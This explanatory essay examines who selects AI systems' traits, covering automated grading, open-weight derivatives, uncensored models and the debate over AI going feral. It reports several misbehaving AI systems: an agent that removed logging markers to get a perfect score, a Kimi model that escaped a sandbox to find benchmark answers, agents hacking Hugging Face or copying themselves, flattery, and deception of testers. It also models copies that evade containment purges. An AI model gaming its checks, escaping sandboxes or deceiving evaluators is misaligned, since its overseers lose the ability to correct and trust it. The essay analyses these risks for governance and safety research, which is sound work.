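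An AI grader can agree with people on most answers and still apply a different criterion. For example, people might approve only the candid answers in a set of 90 candid and 10 flattering ones. One grader makes mistakes at random and approves 73% of the candid answers and 27% of the flattering ones. Another approves 80% of the candid answers and 90% of the flattering ones. Both agree with people on 73% of the answers, but training with the first would make a model more candid, while training with the second would make it more flattering. Developers therefore need to check agreement separately for each trait they care about.

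### Writing the tests and choosing what to train

An AI system can write a test for another system while people keep control of the final standard. In one of the *Hyperagents* experiments, agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. People set the goal of raising the robot's torso as high as possible, and they scored each reward function by how well the trained robot did. Rewarding height directly scored 0.348, while the agents' reward functions scored 0.372 because they nearly always led the robot to jump instead of just standing tall.

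This arrangement works because height is easy to measure. Nobody has a comparable measure for honesty or good judgement, so a developer who asked AI to write tests for these traits would have to check the tests some other way. In OpenAI's June 2026 training for beneficial traits, researchers still chose the traits. The company's staged reviews also rely partly on real programming work, which is harder for a test-writer to bias.

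People also still decide what to train next, as far as the companies' published accounts show. Anthropic describes agents that can build and train models themselves as a future development, and says of full self-improvement that "we are not there yet". OpenAI's proposed reviews of training runs would also leave the decision to people.

A developer would no longer set the criterion if AI wrote the tests and nobody checked them against an independent human standard. The same would be true if AI decided what to train next and could disregard the results of human tests, because those tests could then have no effect on selection, like the benchmark in a DGM with the 10 set to zero. A developer that automates grading still sets the criterion as long as people write the standard, check the grades and can overrule them.

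A developer could test for a handover most directly by changing the human standard and checking whether the resulting models change. It could rewrite one principle in its constitution, run the same automated process on two copies of a model, one using the original principle and the other using the new one, and compare the results. If the copies behave alike in the situations the principle covers, the principle doesn't determine the outcome.

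Records of how often people overrule AI decisions would help too, but a low rate could mean either that the decisions are excellent or that the reviewers are approving everything. Developers could tell these apart by inserting some deliberately bad decisions and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Regulators have no agreed test of this kind. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings will be hard to use in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. The redactions in METR's report suggest that regulators would also need evidence that companies don't publish.

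### If AI labour makes design easier

Automation could also give developers more control, a possibility Alex Mallen raises as a limit on the behavioral selection model. Today's training uses a lot of computing power and little labour per behaviour. Mallen suggests that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, companies might have enough AI labour to deliberately shape a new model in fine detail. He thinks development might become a bit more like older AI, in which programmers specified by hand how a system should work. Arguments about which motivations training selects would then be much less useful for prediction.

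This is plausible given the quantities involved. If a person took five minutes to review each training episode, a million episodes would take about 42 working years. About 3,500 copies of a model, working round the clock at the same pace, could review them in a day. They could find and repair faulty tests before training strengthened the wrong motivation. Other copies might examine a model's internals after each change. Developers would regain much of an engineer's ability to inspect and correct a design, which a pigeon breeder lacks.

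The AI workers would need criteria for all these small decisions. Where the developer's instructions are precise, the workers could follow them, which would give more power to whoever writes the instructions. If OpenAI had replaced the testers who disliked the flattering GPT-4o with AI systems told to maximise the metrics, it might have heard no objection.

Where the instructions are vague, the workers would have to rely on dispositions from their own training. A model that learned to value agreeable answers might write tests that favour agreeable successors without planning to. A reward-seeking model might apply whatever standard it expected its own grader to reward.

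Small errors could accumulate if each generation of models supplied the criterion for the next. Suppose each criterion has a correlation of 0.95 with the previous one, and the errors are independent. After ten generations, the correlation with the original human criterion would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If developers instead corrected each generation against the original, the correlation would stay at 0.95. Even with fine control over each model, people would therefore need to keep a standard that the models couldn't revise in order to preserve their values.

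Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that systems of self-improving agents include a part that the agents can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. Their experiment suggests that this part would have to include both the scoring program and the code that records what an agent has done, since that is where the agent with the perfect score removed the markers.

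## Openly released models: selection by anyone who can copy and modify them

A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but it can't withdraw one whose weights (the model's parameters) it has published. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the published model, train it further and release the result, which others can then copy or change. The developer's criteria shaped the starting model, but other people decide which versions are made from it and how widely they spread. Similarly, Robert Bakewell's choices shaped the sheep from which Buckley and Burgess bred their flocks, but Buckley and Burgess chose which descendants to breed.

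Most of this activity takes place on Hugging Face, a website where people publish models for others to download. Derivatives there include fine-tuned versions, mergers of several models, and quantised copies, which store the parameters less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.

### Tracing descent on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of the 1.86 million models then on the site. They traced descent through tags in which uploaders name the parent model. To measure resemblance, they compared the text of each model's metadata, which includes its licence, languages and task. The traits in this study are therefore labels that people attach to models, not the models' weights or behaviour.

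Fine-tuned models from the same family had more similar metadata than random pairs, as expected if metadata is inherited. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, and random mutation would produce the opposite. Suppose a parent has 10 tags, and 3 of them are changed in each child. If the changes are random, each child shares 7 tags with the parent but only about 5 with its sibling. If the changes are the same in both children, they share all 10 tags with each other but still only 7 with the parent. People who fine-tune a model therefore seem to change its metadata in similar ways.

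The changes also tended to go in one direction:

- Licences differed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs. They usually moved from restrictive commercial terms to permissive ones, or to "copyleft" terms, which require derivatives to stay open.
- Descendants listed fewer languages than their ancestors, and increasingly just English.
- A child's documentation was about half as long as its parent's, and in about 30% of derivatives it included wording that suggests a program wrote it.
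- The listed task changed in 23% of pairs, typically from basic tasks such as filling in missing words towards more specialised ones.

Some of the licence changes probably break the parent model's terms. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include Google's agreement. Yet when a Gemma descendant's licence changes, the new one is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such requirement. Laufer and colleagues infer that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement, but carelessness would also explain the changes. Fine-tuning software fills in some documentation automatically, so sibling models may look alike partly because the same program described them. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that this automation and changes to the site's forms affect what people report.

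### Changed labels are not yet selection

Laufer and colleagues interpret these trends as responses to pressures from the market or from habits among developers. However, a difference between parent and child is a source of variation. Selection occurs when some models have more descendants than others because of a trait. An equation due to George Price separates the two:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

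Here z is a parent's trait, w is its number of children, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the average difference between its children's trait and its own. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures changes made in copying.

Suppose a model with a restrictive licence has 6 children, 2 of which switch to a permissive licence, while a permissively licensed model has 4 children that all keep its licence. The permissive share rises from 50% of the parents to 60% of the children. Selection lowered the share by 10 percentage points, because the restrictive model had more children, and relabelling raised it by 20. The drift that Laufer and colleagues found is evidence of relabelling, and doesn't show that permissive models have more descendants.

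Download figures show the opposite trend. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with open-use licences receive a declining share of downloads, and that models whose licences include acceptable-use policies are mostly replacing them. Downloads don't measure how many models are derived from each one, so these figures don't settle what selection favours, but they are a good reason not to infer people's preferences from relabelling alone.

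### What downloads and derivatives can show

Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million models by July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026). Earlier research had found that over 60% of its models had no documented parent. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) combines several metadata fields to recover missing links between models and their parents. *modelDNA* compares samples of the models' weights, which can reveal a model's ancestry when the uploader left it out or misstated it.

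The best recent figures on adoption come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 leading open language models. The winner depends on the measure of success.

| Measure | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads by March 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen | 942 million, against 476 million for Meta's Llama |
| New derivatives, February 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen | 69%, against 11% for Llama |
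| Text processed through the service OpenRouter, January 2026 | DeepSeek | 31%, against 27% for Xiaomi |
| Downloads relative to other large general models | OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super | 17 to 20 times the target for their size |

A download is any request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model every hour adds thousands to the model's count in a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one. Counts of derivatives can also mislead, because they depend on uploaders' tags and can include spam. Lambert and Brand attribute an odd jump in these counts in June 2024 mostly to spam, even though they had excluded models with five downloads or fewer.

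These figures can show that a lineage has spread, but not why. Six small Qwen 3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models from six other developers combined. That suggests people wanted something small and convenient. Whatever tendencies Alibaba had trained into those models spread with them, as a correlated response. To show that people select for candour, for example, researchers would need to compare descendants of one base model that are the same age and size but differ in candour.

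### What descendants keep

The starting model can limit its descendants for a long time. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used Laufer and colleagues' data to study how the ability to process images spreads. Of 22,928 fine-tuned children of text-generating models, only 50 (0.2%) had gained this ability. Of the 1,063 fine-tuned models that could process images, 94.5% had a parent that could too. Adding vision requires new components and data, so most people who want it start from a model that has it.

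A tendency to refuse harmful requests is much easier to lose. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) at 10a Labs, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face for models from which people had deliberately removed this tendency. They found 3,471 published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. They used a language model to classify what they found and didn't check its accuracy against human judgements, so the totals are approximate. An earlier study they cite found that such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

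Demand for these models is real but hard to measure. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a different method and counted 11,598 of them, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The ten most popular had at least 2.5 million each, so the average is a poor guide to the typical model. Garcia and colleagues also found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models. They classed a quarter of these applications as explicitly malicious and the rest, including many general chatbots, as ambiguous.

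### One selector or thousands?

Selection through the redistribution of uncensored models is concentrated in a few accounts. At least 1,055 accounts had produced these models and at least 1,011 had redistributed them, but three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. Cebrian measures concentration among founding models as one divided by the sum of their squared shares. By that measure, the redistributors are about as concentrated as seven equally active accounts would be.

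The three busiest accounts choose models in different ways. One takes requests, so users often choose what it copies. Another looked for models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring. The third has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds. The 364 uncensored ones seem to be included only because its software converts so many models, so perhaps nobody chose them for their lack of refusals. A program that copied every model equally often wouldn't be selecting, since it wouldn't change the mix, but it would still make each model harder to get rid of.

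Convenience also spreads traits that nobody has compared. One family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama, a popular tool for running models, offers it by default. The developers wanted an uncensored model, but many apparently took the one that was easiest to install, which spread its other tendencies without the model having to copy itself.

People's conflicting preferences are more likely to cancel out when they have to share a model. If 5% of ChatGPT's users wanted a default model that never refused, the other 95% could outvote them. On Hugging Face, the 5% can modify a model and keep their own version. The average model might hardly change, but the range of available models would widen. For a risk such as cyberattacks, the most dangerous available model matters more than the average one.

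People who modify models develop similar preferences when they have the same practical needs. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters receive about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, and 41% of the uncensored models and copies have between 3 and 8 billion, small enough to run on a good laptop. The drift towards English and shorter documentation may have similar causes. There is no comparable evidence about honesty or flattery, because the large family-tree studies measured models' labels, not their behaviour. Whether so many people modifying models independently can keep the models' evolution under human control is disputed.

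### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to limit a new model's hacking ability before releasing it openly. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of its open model K3. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding skills. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as saying it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open release.

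*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled K3.1 Pro's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but removed only a sixth of its improvement over K3. It would have gained 57 points without the cuts and still gained about 48. General coding skill may account for much of the remaining gain. The cuts do seem to have kept Moonshot from releasing a model better at this test than DeepSeek's open model, which people could already download.

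AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports an outside test in which the openly released Kimi model roughly matched Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new simulated networks. No open model had reached that level before, though neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

Moonshot published the weights in early November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) noted that users could now run the flagship model independently. It is still unclear what derivatives people have made. AISI tested the original, but there seems to be no published test of whether any derivative has regained the missing hacking ability or refuses less.

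Kimi K3.1 Pro's size limits who can modify it. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, which is far more than an ordinary home computer can handle. The hobbyists who produce most small derivatives can't easily modify this model, so companies, governments and well-funded laboratories are more likely to select its values.

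Cebrian's results are somewhat encouraging for Moonshot, because fine-tuned models rarely gain an ability that the original model lacked. But the comparison with vision is loose, since a text-only model has to acquire vision from nothing, whereas K3.1 Pro already solves 81% of the hacking tasks. Researchers could measure how well the cuts last by running the same hacking and refusal tests on the original and its most popular derivatives every few months.

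### What the developer can still do

Moonshot can no longer recall the model, but it keeps some influence through the licence. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model's page on Hugging Face, lists a custom licence rather than a standard open one. A large company that builds a product on the model has lawyers who will read the terms, and it has assets that a court could reach. Someone who posts a modified copy anonymously has much less to fear, and the Gemma descendants show how easily licence terms get lost when people modify a model and release the result.

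A developer that hosts its model has more direct control, but only over its own service. Moonshot runs K3.1 Pro in its apps and sells access to it, and it can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban customers there. The model's size prevents many people from running it themselves, but other companies with enough hardware can host it under their own rules. Hugging Face can also take models down, but it had flagged only 16.5% of the uncensored models counted in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. When it later removed one of the three busiest redistributors, the copies that had already spread remained available. Because redistribution is so concentrated, acting early against a few accounts would probably achieve more than removing producers one at a time.

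Once a model is openly released, the developer's strongest influence over what people use and modify may be its next release. In August 2026, Moonshot's K3 escaped a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can't correct the copies of K3 that people already have, but it can give them a reason to switch to a successor that behaves better. People have switched models before. Llama's share of new derivatives fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, while Qwen's rose. But competitors can draw people away in the same way. If Moonshot's next model were safer but less useful than DeepSeek's, many modifiers would presumably start from DeepSeek's, and Moonshot's criteria would shape fewer descendants.

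A rule that binds competing developers would reduce that problem. In October China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws. If the final rules cover published weights, all Chinese developers would have to consider their models' hacking ability before release, and none could ignore it to attract people who modify models.

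## Breeding or wild evolution: the dispute over when developers lose control of selection

People who modify an open model take over some of the selection from its developer. Hendrycks expects competition to eventually take selection away from all developers, including those that never publish a model's weights. He argued in 2023 that competition among companies and armed forces may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. If both claims are right, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, whatever their original developers wanted. His critics agree that blind selection would be dangerous, but they doubt that companies and their customers are selecting blindly.

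### How competition could favour selfish AI

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an AI system propagate, often at others' expense, even if the system doesn't intend this. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat them both. This helps the fluke reproduce, though the fluke is unaware of it.

Hendrycks argues that companies will save money by handing more decisions to AI agents, which will force their rivals to follow. People will check the agents' work carefully at first, then stop after months without a serious mistake. Companies will also constrain their agents differently. One might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent will tend to earn more because it has more options, though how much more depends on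 enforcement. If a crime earns $10,000 and the authorities catch 2% of offenders, the crime is profitable on average unless the fine is at least $500,000.

Armed forces might face a harsher choice. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons but are certain to lose the war without them. They may well take the risk, even though losing control could be worse for everyone than losing the war.

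He compares generations of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and large language models picked up abilities that their developers hadn't planned. At each step developers gave up some understanding in return for performance. This history supports the claim that competition can override a preference for transparency, but opaque systems aren't necessarily selfish.

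Hendrycks also cites Fisher's fundamental theorem, which links the speed of adaptation to the amount of variation. A version of it follows from the replicator equation. If each type i has a share p_i and a fixed fitness r_i, average fitness rises at the rate

dr̄/dt = Σ r_i p_i(r_i − r̄) = Var(r)

Thousands of differently customised agents would therefore adapt faster than a few similar ones. The theorem does not specify which traits make a type fit, so the claim about selfishness depends on the second premise.

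Hendrycks examines whether the mechanisms that produce altruism in nature would protect people from AI systems. Reciprocity lasts only while each side has something to offer, which is why people rarely cooperate with ravens. Kin selection favours helping a relative if the relative's benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss, and AI systems would be far more closely related to one another than to people. Once people stopped contributing, a group of AI systems that included them would lose to a group that didn't. Moral reasoning might restrain AI systems, but only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the systems act on them.

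Hendrycks argues in an appendix that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. The obvious objection is that people, not nature, choose which AI systems to build. Hendrycks replies that companies select whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices mostly reflect competitive pressure.

### Why foresight makes evolution less Darwinian

In a 2025 reply in *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's three conditions to show that natural selection applies to AI, but dog breeding also meets those conditions. His examples of natural selection producing selfishness are animals such as lions and flukes, which evolved without a breeder.

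Their alternative comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He places each evolving population in a "Darwinian space" made up of several scales. These include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how smooth the fitness landscape is (whether small changes in design usually make small differences to success), and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Wild animal populations are near the Darwinian end of most scales. Empires are further away because, although some grow faster than others, they have no clear offspring.

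Boudry and Friederich think that AI development is far from the typical case on several scales.

| Scale | Typical evolution in the wild | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and recombination | Largely engineers' deliberate changes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a new design from scratch |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from rivals' products and ideas |
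| Selection | Blind | Guided by people with some foresight |
| Control of reproduction | The organisms themselves | People |

They think the most important difference is that selection is guided by breeders, who can cancel out an advantage that a trait would have in the wild. For example, biting might win a dog more food and give it 10% more pups in the wild. But if owners let only one biter in ten breed, biters average 0.11 pups for every pup of a gentle dog, so that 10% hardly matters.

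Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. House cats are a borderline case, because most of them choose their own mates. By this standard AI is thoroughly domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and copying itself.

Domestication can favour docility even in a fiercely competitive market, because competition doesn't determine what customers want. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about nuclear power. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aviation or nuclear power, because it has so many uses that regulators can't list the ways it might fail, and because engineers don't fully understand how it works. But breeders knew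 nothing of genetics for most of history, and their selection still wasn't blind, although it sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

The comparison with airlines is helpful only up to a point, because everyone hears about a plane crash, while a user may never learn that a chatbot's flattery led to a bad decision. After users complained in 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o's most blatant flattery within days, but a milder version stayed for months. Competition will probably favour the kinds of docility that customers notice and value, which leaves out much of what people mean by safety.

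Boudry and Friederich distinguish "domesticated" from "safe". An army that selected AI systems for killing efficiently would have domesticated them in the technical sense, just as people have bred some dogs to fight. They also accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's conclusion. AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power over many generations could evolve a drive to dominate and resist anyone who tried to switch them off. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral".

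They are less convincing about deception. One objection is that an AI system that understood its breeders' criterion might hide its selfishness. They reply that this argument risks being circular, because such a system would have to be selfish already. But a motive to hide need not come from earlier generations of selfish systems. Reinforcement learning made one version of o3 more attentive to its grader within a single training run. A safety test can also raise the proportion of misaligned models that behave well in tests, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone.

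They also reassure readers that a superintelligent AI in charge of its own development would plan it deliberately, so selection still wouldn't be blind. That may be so, but the AI would then set the criterion for selection, and people would still have lost control of it.

### Selection for usefulness

In *The Resource Frame*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by asking what gets selected. An organism that dies young passes nothing on, so every surviving lineage consists of organisms that kept themselves alive. AI developers select parameters, architectures, training procedures and datasets for how well they perform a task. This process doesn't reward a system for surviving. Many AI products also combine several models for a single job and dissolve the group afterwards, which leaves no lasting individual to preserve.

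Drexler thinks that language models can imitate the desire to survive, because they learn from text by people who have it. He expects an imitated desire to depend on context and to be easier to change than a drive that shaped the whole organism. He also accepts that a system pursuing long-term goals would have reason to protect itself, but denies that intelligence alone gives a system such goals.

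He emphasises the danger that people will get what they select for. Developers select AI systems to be useful and pleasing, much as farmers selected domestic animals. Social-media companies likewise selected algorithms for engagement, and the algorithms increased it but also caused addiction and polarisation. AI systems that are very good at pleasing people could weaken human judgement without pursuing any goals of their own.

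Surviving and pleasing are harder to tell apart when customers help decide which models stay in service. Hendrycks predicted in 2023 that people would become attached to charming AI systems and protest plans to destroy them, and he counted such charm as selfish behaviour. People did protest when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, and the company restored it for six months. Drexler could describe the same events as selection for pleasing people, and neither description implies that GPT-4o wanted to survive.

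Drexler argues that his opponents carry the heavier burden of proof because they have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he only has to show that some capable designs remain steerable. This works against the claim that safe AI is impossible, but not against Hendrycks, who accepts that some developers may build unselfish systems and predicts that other developers' systems will outcompete them. To answer him, Drexler would also have to show that the steerable designs can compete in the market.

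### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, two biologists and an AI researcher published a paper in PNAS about AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, could give way to ecosystem scenarios, in which they don't. The danger doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence, since even simple programs such as those in Tierra evolve into parasites in an ecosystem. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without having a brain.

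The three also argue that Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. Farmers selected cattle for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect whether a fence can hold the animals. Developers select AI for cognitive capacity, the advantage that has let people control other species.

Boudry answered in a Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and in a letter to PNAS. A longer version of Boudry's reply gives chess programs as a counterexample. People have selected them for strength for decades, and they now easily beat grandmasters, but they are no harder to control than before.

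Chess programs do show that skill needn't bring a wish to escape. But skill at chess doesn't help a program escape, just as giving more milk doesn't help a cow escape. An agent that is good at finding software flaws could use the same skill on the sandbox that contains it, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026. Selection for general capability probably increases the ability to escape, but it may not increase the inclination, since AISI found that more capable models were no more likely to cheat. If so, developers will depend more on controlling inclinations as their models improve.

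#### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues also object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control of selection. A company may select for docility, but platforms then select for engagement, criminals select for usefulness in attacks, and the market selects for early release. Open models are easy to copy and modify, so thousands of people do the selecting. Boudry quotes them as saying that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

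Boudry replies that selection by many uncoordinated people is still breeding. Medieval crops and most breeds of dog came from thousands of people making their own choices, without a central programme and often without thinking about the long-term result. He also expects breeders with different tastes to develop AI in different directions, which makes it less likely that one selfish type will take over.

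People have modified open models for many different purposes, which partly supports him. But users with different aims can still select for the same trait, as the demand for small models shows. If most users found that agents worked faster with less supervision, independence could spread in the same way.

#### Containment that selects for evasion

Müller and colleagues' third objection is that imperfect containment selects for systems that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In a hypothetical case, a million copies of an AI system are spreading across the internet, and ten of them are unusually hard to detect. Both kinds multiply tenfold between purges, but each purge deletes 99% of the ordinary copies and only half of the evasive ones.

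| Purges so far | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,010 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 50 | 100,050 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 250 | 10,250 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 2,250 |
| 4 | 100 | 6,250 | 6,350 |
| 5 | 10 | 31,250 | 31,260 |

After the first three purges, 99.8% of the copies are gone, which seems like a great success. But most of the remaining copies are evasive, and the total begins to grow again.

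The HUN-REN announcement concludes that human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete", but less control may be enough. The evasive copies multiply only tenfold between purges, so they too would decline if each purge deleted more than 90% of them. Containment doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to outpace the growth of every variant, including any new ones.

Boudry largely accepts this objection. He thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, by accident or through malice, and would be hard to eradicate. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a true catastrophe. Parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, and defenders would have docile AI systems to help them.

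Boudry himself notes one exception to this pattern, which is that humans hunted several species of large animal to extinction. That seems the closer comparison for an AI system that plans better than its opponents. If so, his optimism depends on the defenders' AI systems remaining loyal and being at least as capable as the feral ones.

#### The reply and Boudry's answer

In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding under human control can go wrong. As AI systems grow more complex, testers can judge them only by their behaviour, or "phenotype", and may miss failures that are rare and catastrophic. *Reply to Boudry* also argues that there is a trade-off between how useful an AI system is and how well people can control it.

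A standard calculation shows how much testers could miss. If a model fails at random in a fraction f of cases, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − f)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably plausible after a perfect record, which is about 3/n for large n. A model that passes all of 10,000 tests might still fail about once in 3,300 uses, or 300,000 times in a billion. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

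Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that testers will see only behaviour but points out that breeders managed for thousands of years with the same limitation. Breeders, however, could correct their mistakes after discovering them, because a dangerous dog injures only a few people before its owner has it put down. Millions of copies of an AI model can share the same fault, and developers can learn from failures only if the first serious one is small enough to recover from.

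The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think deceptive agents could gain leverage over people and eventually use it to reproduce. Boudry replies that a moth's false eyes are deceptive because they helped its ancestors survive, whereas a language model in use gains nothing from misleading anyone. That seems to overlook selection before release, since a model that misleads its testers may be released when an honest one wouldn't be. Such selection can favour deception even if the model doesn't aim to be released.

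Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which existing AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, sometimes by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that this behaviour didn't evolve, but think it could allow an ecosystem scenario to begin. The biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), takes a position between the two sides. He agrees that escape will always be possible, but thinks recent trends in AI don't yet amount to a major evolutionary transition, a change on the scale of the origin of multicellular life.

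### Facts, words and precaution

Some of this dispute is about the word "selection". Boudry compares AI that companies select for engagement to cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be addictive. He blames the companies' pursuit of profit and rejects any talk of "selfish" products. Müller and colleagues ask who was really in control when people bred cannabis to be stronger. Both sides expect the same addictive product and the same harm to its users, so no observation could settle which description is right.

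Hendrycks's claim that commercial choices are natural selection is partly factual. He thinks that developers who select for safety at the expense of performance will lose out, and researchers could study this by measuring how many customers a company loses when it makes a model more candid or more cautious. If the loss is small, the company has a real choice. If the loss would bankrupt it, the company can still reject a flattering model, but customers will get one from somebody else.

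The two sides also disagree about other facts. Evaluators can check whether models get better at escaping, or more inclined to try, as they become more capable. Studies of modified models can show whether independent users favour the same traits. Nobody can yet test whether defenders would keep up with feral AI, although experiments in sealed networks might give some idea.

Whichever of these answers is right, a criterion isn't good merely because a person applied it. People chose to breed fighting dogs, and OpenAI chose to reward GPT-4o for users' approval. A selector may be malicious, use a poor proxy, or lack the means to apply a better criterion. Darwin's pigeon fanciers weren't even aware of the breed they were creating. Conversely, agents became more accurate in the arithmetic market that fined them for mistakes, though a bookkeeping rule selected them rather than a person. Knowing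 that a person chose mainly helps to identify who could choose differently next time.

The rest of the dispute is about how much to give up for safety while the facts are uncertain. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want governments to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse.

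Boudry objects that the principle tends to leave out the harm that caution can cause. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine in 2021 for fear of blood clots, although Covid caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He is more sympathetic to a narrower principle for catastrophic and irreversible risks, and he supports the three researchers' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

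Their agreement on this ban is unsurprising, because few people would lose much by it. Complete central control over AI reproduction would cause far greater losses, since it would presumably end the publication of open weights and the research and competition that depend on them. A government could therefore adopt the ban now without deciding which side is right about precaution, but it would have to weigh those losses before deciding about open weights.

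### Thresholds for losing control

Rana and Singh want regulators to assess whether an AI system, together with the software around it, "can become a lineage". Their proposed assessment covers five properties:

- whether the system can start new copies of itself without human help;
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
- whether it can produce variants, for example by rewriting or fine-tuning itself;
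- whether anything selects among the variants, such as rewards, sales or success at evading controls;
- whether it can act on its surroundings, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run. An ordinary pre-release test would cover only the agent's first version. They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools and merged models. They would also set conditions for release: the agent must not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, developers must be able to revoke each variant, and the agent must pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions.

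These conditions are practical, and records of descent would help identify which variants share a fault. But most of them are prohibitions, and the proposal doesn't specify how much persistence or variation is too much. The five properties also don't show who sets the selection criterion. The Darwin Gödel Machine had inheritance, variation and selection, yet people could change its benchmarks or stop it. An open model that can't copy itself may still have escaped its developer's control, because people copy it.

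Developers could therefore stop being the main selector well before any AI system becomes a lineage. One sign would be that they could no longer withdraw a model. If a company stopped supporting a model and most of the copies were still running months later, other parties would be deciding which copies persist. A company that can withdraw its models could still be following someone else's criterion, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. As with automated AI research, developers can also test their influence by changing their criterion. If they begin to select strongly for candour and the models people actually use become no more candid, developers aren't the main selector for that trait.

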